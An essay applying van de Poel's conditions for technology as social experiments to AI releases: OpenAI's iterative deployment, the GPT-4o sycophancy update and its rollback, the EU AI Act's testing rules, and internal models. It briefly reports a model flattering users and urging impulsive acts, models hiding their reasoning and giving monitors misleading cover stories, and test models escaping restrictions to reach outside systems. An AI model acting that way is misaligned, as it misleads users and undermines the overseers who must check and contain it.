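### The conditions that are hardest to meet

Condition 1 requires sponsors to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory and field tests, before they involve society. It fits the Kegworth engine exactly, but the manufacturer thought it had tested the engine enough. The condition's effect therefore depends almost entirely on who decides which tests are reasonable, and the company that would have to pay for them is a poor choice.

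Condition 3 requires both the ability and the willingness to stop, and willingness tends to decline as people come to depend on a technology. By the time first-generation biofuels became controversial in the European Union, for example, many member states had an economic interest in them, and attempts to change the EU's policy met fierce resistance. Van de Poel therefore adds a separate condition against lock-in. Stopping also does not necessarily undo the harm. If a company stops making a herbicide, the dioxin already in the soil stays there.

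Conscious scaling up, condition 5, comes from Popper. A small trial limits how many people can be harmed, but for the same reason it is bad at detecting rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no such injuries. If the company then sells the product to ten million people, about a thousand of them will be seriously injured. Each enlargement is therefore a new test, and monitoring has to continue after the pilot ends.

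Condition 11 replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body. One person can no longer veto an experiment, but a majority could impose sacrifices on a few. Van de Poel relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent that. He leaves open which bodies qualify, and a national one may not be enough, since fallout from Chernobyl reached countries whose parliaments had never approved the reactor.

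Condition 13, the ability to withdraw, may be the hardest to meet. Joost Mollen (2023) examined it in live-in laboratories, experimental homes whose residents are also research subjects. If the laboratory is someone's main residence, leaving the study means losing their home. Mollen argues that this loss penalizes withdrawal and constrains the resident's liberty, and that using such homes as main residences is therefore ethically problematic.

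Withdrawing is even harder when the risk is collective. The neighbours of a nuclear plant can withdraw only by moving away. If any neighbour could instead have the plant shut down, each would hold the veto that van de Poel objects to. His argument against requiring everyone's consent therefore seems to count equally against his condition 13, that subjects be able to withdraw.

Mollen's dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), concludes more broadly that people who test technology in public cannot uphold consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering what they do, partly because they cannot identify the individuals affected. He calls for a new research ethics rather than a ban on such tests or an excuse each time they break the existing rules. That project is reasonable, but disruption to current practice is not a sufficient basis for deciding what the new rules should be, since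 consent requirements also severely altered some medical research, as they were meant to.

### When the conditions conflict

Van de Poel could answer that the withdrawal condition must sometimes be set aside. He treats all sixteen of his conditions as prima facie obligations, which bind unless stronger moral reasons override them, so an experiment that fails one may still be permissible. By contrast, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues hold that their eight principles are each necessary, and together sufficient, for clinical research to be ethical.

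He doesn't rank the conditions and says they are not a checklist. When two of them conflict, people have to argue about the particular case. If applying them often leads to morally bad results, people should revise the conditions. He thinks it would be hubris to offer a framework that settled every case without further discussion.

This is candid, but it gives sponsors a lot of discretion. A company that finds withdrawal inconvenient can nearly always point to a benefit large enough to outweigh it. So it matters a great deal who hears the argument and whether they can refuse, but van de Poel leaves the question of how to organise such debates for another article.

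### Does the question about experiments add anything?

The philosopher Martin Peterson doubts that any of this needs the idea of an experiment. He objected to the idea in *New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments* (2013). Van de Poel replied the same year in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*, which opens with the objection that his proposal would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with a question about experimenting with it. Peterson returned to the dispute in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) and criticised three possible motivations for the idea.

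The objection is strong. Suppose a technology meets all sixteen conditions, so its benefits are reasonable to expect, its risks are limited and fairly shared, and a legitimate public body has approved it. These are already the reasons anyone would give for accepting the technology, and calling it an experiment does not strengthen them. People can also demand monitoring and a way to stop without using the word "experiment".

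The best reply is that people can approve a trial of a technology and still reject its general release. To judge whether nuclear energy is acceptable, they need to know its consequences, which they do not know while the technology is experimental. But they can judge whether someone may try it in one place, on a given scale, with arrangements for stopping, and they can reconsider as experience accumulates. Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel (2012), in *The ethics of nuclear power*, took this view of nuclear energy, which they called an ongoing social experiment.

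Peterson could accept all of this and ask whether a gradual, monitored introduction is acceptable without calling it an experiment, so the word is not logically necessary. It is useful mostly because it prompts a comparison with medicine. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) points out that a revolutionary cancer drug would have needed a decade of trials, while Steve Jobs could launch the iPhone without any, although the consequences of near-universal smartphone use were uncertain. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the comparison makes it harder to avoid stating them.

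It is unknown whether the approach works better in practice. Peterson's own textbook discusses it alongside formal assessment before release, which the United States practised from 1972 to 1995. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the textbook chapter, nobody has formally tested the experimental alternative in an institution.

### The charge that the concept explains nothing

Krohn and Weyer's definition of an experiment excluded most social change, but Van de Poel's is wider. He considers the introduction of a new technology a de facto experiment because unanticipated social consequences are likely however carefully people prepare. But that is equally true of a new law or a marriage. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* allows that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree. If everything new is an experiment, calling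 a technology an experiment doesn't distinguish it from anything else that is new.

Some philosophers of technology object more specifically to the lack of control. In the natural and social sciences, an experimenter stands outside the system under study, sets its conditions and can intervene in it. But an electricity network includes its operators, billing arrangements and the laws that govern it. Operators may strike, or break a protocol for moral reasons, and nobody controls the whole network from outside. If engineers also keep redesigning the network, it is unclear which system they have tested. These critics therefore urge caution about borrowing rules such as informed consent from ordinary experiments.

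Van de Poel's criterion of operating experience excludes some things, and a difference of degree can still matter. He also distinguishes a de facto experiment from the deliberate one it could become if people added monitoring, limits and clear responsibilities. The word "experiment" describes an ordinary product launch only loosely and can suggest control and learning that are absent, but it is quite a demanding standard for how to conduct the launch.

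The moral complaint doesn't depend on scientific control either. If a company exposes someone to an uncertain danger, that person has much the same grievance whether or not a researcher is recording the results. The critics' point is a stronger objection to condition 3, because a system that nobody controls may be impossible to stop.

### Experiments "not called by name"

Another argument for the word is political, since people can hardly ask for a research subject's protections if nobody admits that there is an experiment. Brian Wynne, who had doubted in 1988 that societies learn from unstated assumptions, co-wrote a 2007 expert report for the European Commission with Ulrike Felt and others. In the passages that van de Poel quotes, they describe society as unavoidably experimental and complain that this usually stays out of public view and negotiation. They write that serious ethical and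 social issues arise if citizens routinely become subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh (2025) applies this reasoning to the police, who sometimes try out a surveillance technology and later abandon it because it fails or the community resists. She argues that algorithmic surveillance tools function as experiments on human subjects, without any of the ethical considerations common in conventional research.

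The sociologist Noortje Marres is more suspicious of trials themselves. In *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025), she argues that trials such as street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition turn society into a testing ground while dismantling the conditions for evaluating technology from the standpoint of social life. Stark and Marres had argued in an earlier essay, *Put to the Test*, that today's testing involves more than moving tests from the laboratory into social settings.

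Her criticism has force because a trial's sponsor usually chooses what to measure. A police force could count correct matches and never ask whether people had begun to avoid the street with the camera. It could also answer complaints by saying the project was only a pilot.

Marres's own project page partly answers this by presenting street testing as a source of new forms and sites of accountability as well as new problems. A trial on a public road at least takes place where people can see it. They can hold the sponsor to account if the sponsor has said beforehand what would count as failure and if someone else can end the trial. People tend to expect less of the sponsor when the trial is called a pilot than when it is called an experiment on human subjects.

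Calling something an experiment does not bring legal protection, however. Mollen cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who noted in 2013 that academic researchers must follow robust ethical rules when they experiment on people, while a company can use the same basic techniques on thousands of consumers without having to follow such rules.

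## Releasing AI to the public before its risks are understood

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it releases successive AI models to the public partly to learn from each one and improve the next. It calls this practice iterative deployment. OpenAI is more candid than the sponsors of the implicit experiments Krohn and Weyer describe, who presented their technology as proven. But announcing this policy does not amount to asking the public to take part.

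### The case for early release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that people needed experience with weaker AI systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, it said, so planning in a vacuum was very difficult. Experience with weaker systems would let people adapt, regulate and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". Otherwise the world might get only one chance to handle a very powerful system correctly. OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted.

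This is roughly van de Poel's answer to the control dilemma, except that here a company is applying it to its own products. OpenAI went further in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had at first withheld an early model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. OpenAI explained that it had expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with outsized caution. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

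This works only if early failures are small enough to bear and similar enough to later ones to teach something. OpenAI conceded in the same post that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it wrote that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. In Krohn and Weyer's terms, the experiment had been contained because its effects were too small to matter, and it was becoming less contained.

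Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did say it might limit some models to trusted users or controlled settings. Still, his worry about the burden of proof seems right, because if people learn about a model's dangers mainly by releasing it, they will seldom have incontrovertible evidence beforehand.

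### The case that nobody asked the public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which many prominent figures in AI signed. As Mollen (2025) recounts in *LLMs beyond the lab*, the signatories accused AI companies of racing to develop and release systems whose effects on society were unknowable, uncontrollable and potentially disastrous. They asked the companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no pause followed.

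Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University is more concerned with how the people involved are treated. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, she calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Medicine adopted its rules for experiments on people after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Software companies, by contrast, are used to a "continual beta", in which they never finish the product and observe its users in real time.

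Taylor's examples of the damage include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who cite nonexistent cases in their briefs. Those students and lawyers chose to use the tool, but the lawyers' clients may not have, and her complaint is more convincing when applied to the clients. She also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of an experiment. Telling users to be careful does little to protect people who never used the product.

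Mollen agrees with parts of both sides. He thinks research on language models in real use is necessary. Benchmarks, the standard performance tests, may test only for abilities that researchers already know about, and they can't reproduce the settings in which people will use the model. Some of a model's effects, such as lost jobs, don't appear in the model itself. Forecasts are speculative, and the models are so large and opaque that even their makers find their behaviour hard to predict. But he finds that this research mostly lacks ethical governance, at public agencies as well as companies.

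He explicitly sets aside the broader idea that introducing a technology is itself a social experiment. That makes his claim easier to defend, because a company that runs a trial to collect data can hardly deny that it is doing research. It is harder to decide whether an ordinary product update counts as research when the company also learns from it.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

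The cause was in the training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that was limiting flattery.

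Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those to the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company had to weigh the good test results against a few people's unease, and it chose to rely on the test results.

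Users soon complained. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

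The A/B test comes closest to meeting Krohn and Weyer's definition of an experiment. It had a comparison group and a hypothesis, that users would prefer the update. The full release had no comparison group, and because OpenAI had combined several changes, it could not easily tell which one was to blame. In both cases a single company organised the research, rather than a network of scientific institutions. The full release revealed the fault, even though it was the less rigorous experiment. The A/B test had confirmed its hypothesis, since users did like the flattering model, at least at first.

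By van de Poel's conditions, OpenAI did well on monitoring and stopping, since it restored the old version within about five days, but badly on consent. It expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update, which meant users could not know what they were trying or refuse it.

The release also gave vulnerable people no separate protection. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, citing Bloomberg, that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received them. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring an old model cannot undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. Afterwards, the company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first.

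### How much could a company learn before release?

OpenAI concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. This is true in general, but the GPT-4o update is a poor example. The company already had researchers working on related problems, and it could have added tests for sycophancy to its launch process before the update instead of starting to do so after the rollback. As with the Kegworth engine, the public encountered the fault because of a decision about which tests were enough.

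Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose a company tests a model in 100,000 conversations that are representative of real use and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 100,000, so at 95 per cent confidence the company can rule out only failure rates higher than that. If the public has a billion conversations with the model every day, there could still be 30,000 serious failures a day. There might also be none, but the test can't show this. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need three billion test conversations without a serious failure, as many conversations as the public has in three days.

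Testing a model assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. In November 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a misleading "cover story". A clean test result from such a model is weaker evidence of safety, however many conversations the test covers.

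But there are intermediate steps between a laboratory test and a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. This is very close to the learning cycle that Groß and colleagues recommend. OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence for learning from real use, but much weaker evidence for learning through public release, since the company found these failures before expanding access.

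Another intermediate step came in June 2026, when the US government, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI released the model two weeks later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" in the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). So OpenAI still had things to improve, and could do so without involving the whole public. An elected government also had some say in the release, though this falls well short of the formal approval that van de Poel has in mind.

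Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, propose a fuller sequence for schools. With van de Poel as a co-author, they turn his sixteen conditions into four procedures:

1. **Gradual testing.** Researchers consult the people affected, try a prototype in a controlled setting, and only then run field experiments.
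2. **Detection of risks and side-effects.** Teachers and pupils can report problems, and researchers also look for harms they were not studying, such as pupils coming to depend on the tool.
3. **Explainability and severity.** Researchers register beforehand why they expect the tool to work, so that the experiment is a demanding test of their explanation.
4. **Democratic oversight.** An ethics committee can pass some decisions to a public body.

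Dekker and colleagues propose stricter requirements as the tool takes over more from the teacher. On a six-level scale of automation, they recommend gradual testing for the lower levels and would require it from the fourth, where the teacher sometimes hands over supervision. This seems workable in a school, which has an identifiable group of pupils and can stop using the tool. It would be much harder with a general chatbot that the same pupils already use at home.

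### Consent before a product is on the market

The European Union already requires consent for some trials of AI. Its AI Act has rules for testing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Among other things, the company must:

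- submit a testing plan to the authority that supervises the market and get its approval, which it can usually assume after 30 days without an answer;
- finish within six months, or twelve with an extension;
- obtain the subjects' informed consent, and let them withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
- ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

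Police trials may go ahead without consent if seeking it would prevent the test, but then the trial must not have any negative effect on the subjects.

Much of van de Poel's list is therefore already law for these trials. According to the European Commission's page on *Recital 141*, the safeguards exist because such testing may have consequences for individuals. Products on the market have such consequences too. A company that tests a recruitment tool on 200 applicants needs their consent, but this rule no longer applies once the tool is on sale, when it may assess millions of people. Instead, the company has to meet the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems and monitor the product by reviewing experience from its use to see whether it needs correcting. By requiring this, the legislators accept that people will go on learning about the system after its launch, though they no longer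 call this testing.

A reasonable defence of the difference is that a product on the market should already have met requirements that a trial system is still trying to meet. This defence is weak for now, because the high-risk obligations will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the amendment's most consequential change.

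The provisions that widened opportunities for testing applied sooner, from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendment opened the existing scheme to AI in more kinds of regulated products and allowed member states to set up schemes for other kinds. The consent rules still apply in those schemes, but the requirement that people can reverse the system's decisions does not.

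None of these testing rules would have covered the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT was already on the market and a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Who sees the results, and who can undo them

Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's two accounts of it and from users' complaints. Users could recognise flattery in their own conversations and show it to others, but they could not have detected a fault that appeared only in the statistics of millions of conversations, because only the company has that data. Mollen worries that knowledge about AI is becoming concentrated in private companies, which may have commercial reasons not to share it and also decide what is worth studying.

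He also doubts that finding a fault early helps as much as van de Poel hopes. He argues that engineers can redesign a toaster after an accident but can't simply alter a language model to remove one bad outcome, so monitoring may at best lead to a recall. OpenAI's main remedy for GPT-4o was a recall. But his view now looks somewhat too pessimistic, because by July 2026 the company was using failures observed in use to retrain a model and improve its safeguards.

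OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on systems it controlled. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. Once other people have copied the weights, the company cannot recall them, and someone can modify the model to remove its safeguards. In this respect, published weights are more like dioxin in the soil. Publishing them lets outside researchers examine the model, which partly answers the complaint about private knowledge, but it makes van de Poel's conditions on stopping the experiment and reversing harm very hard to meet.

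The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against it. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the system was released, for example as open source. This is realistic, because providers cannot correct copies they do not control, but it may also mean that a company has less of a duty to correct its model if it gives up the ability to do so.

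### Keeping a model inside the company

If releasing a model is an experiment on society, withholding it might seem to put the experiment back in the laboratory. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that by late 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, which goes further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

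Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right by Krohn and Weyer's standard, because containment depends on a model's effects, not on who has access to it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI itself both reported that in 2026 some models under test got past their restrictions and reached real outside systems. OpenAI's precautions reflect the same concern. When it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical hacking abilities, it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

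An internal model can also affect the world through the work people do with it. If a mathematician uses an unreleased model to prove a theorem, other mathematicians can check the proof before relying on it. Software and research that goes into training the next model are harder to check, and a company may use them without outsiders knowing which model produced them.

Withholding a model still has advantages. Far fewer people are exposed to it, the weights stay private unless someone steals them, and the company has a better chance of switching it off. But outsiders learn less about it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about a flattering model that only its staff used. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and the public has even less opportunity to check whether they do when a model is kept internal. If such a model can affect people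 outside the company, the approval that van de Poel asks for should cover training and internal use as well as release.
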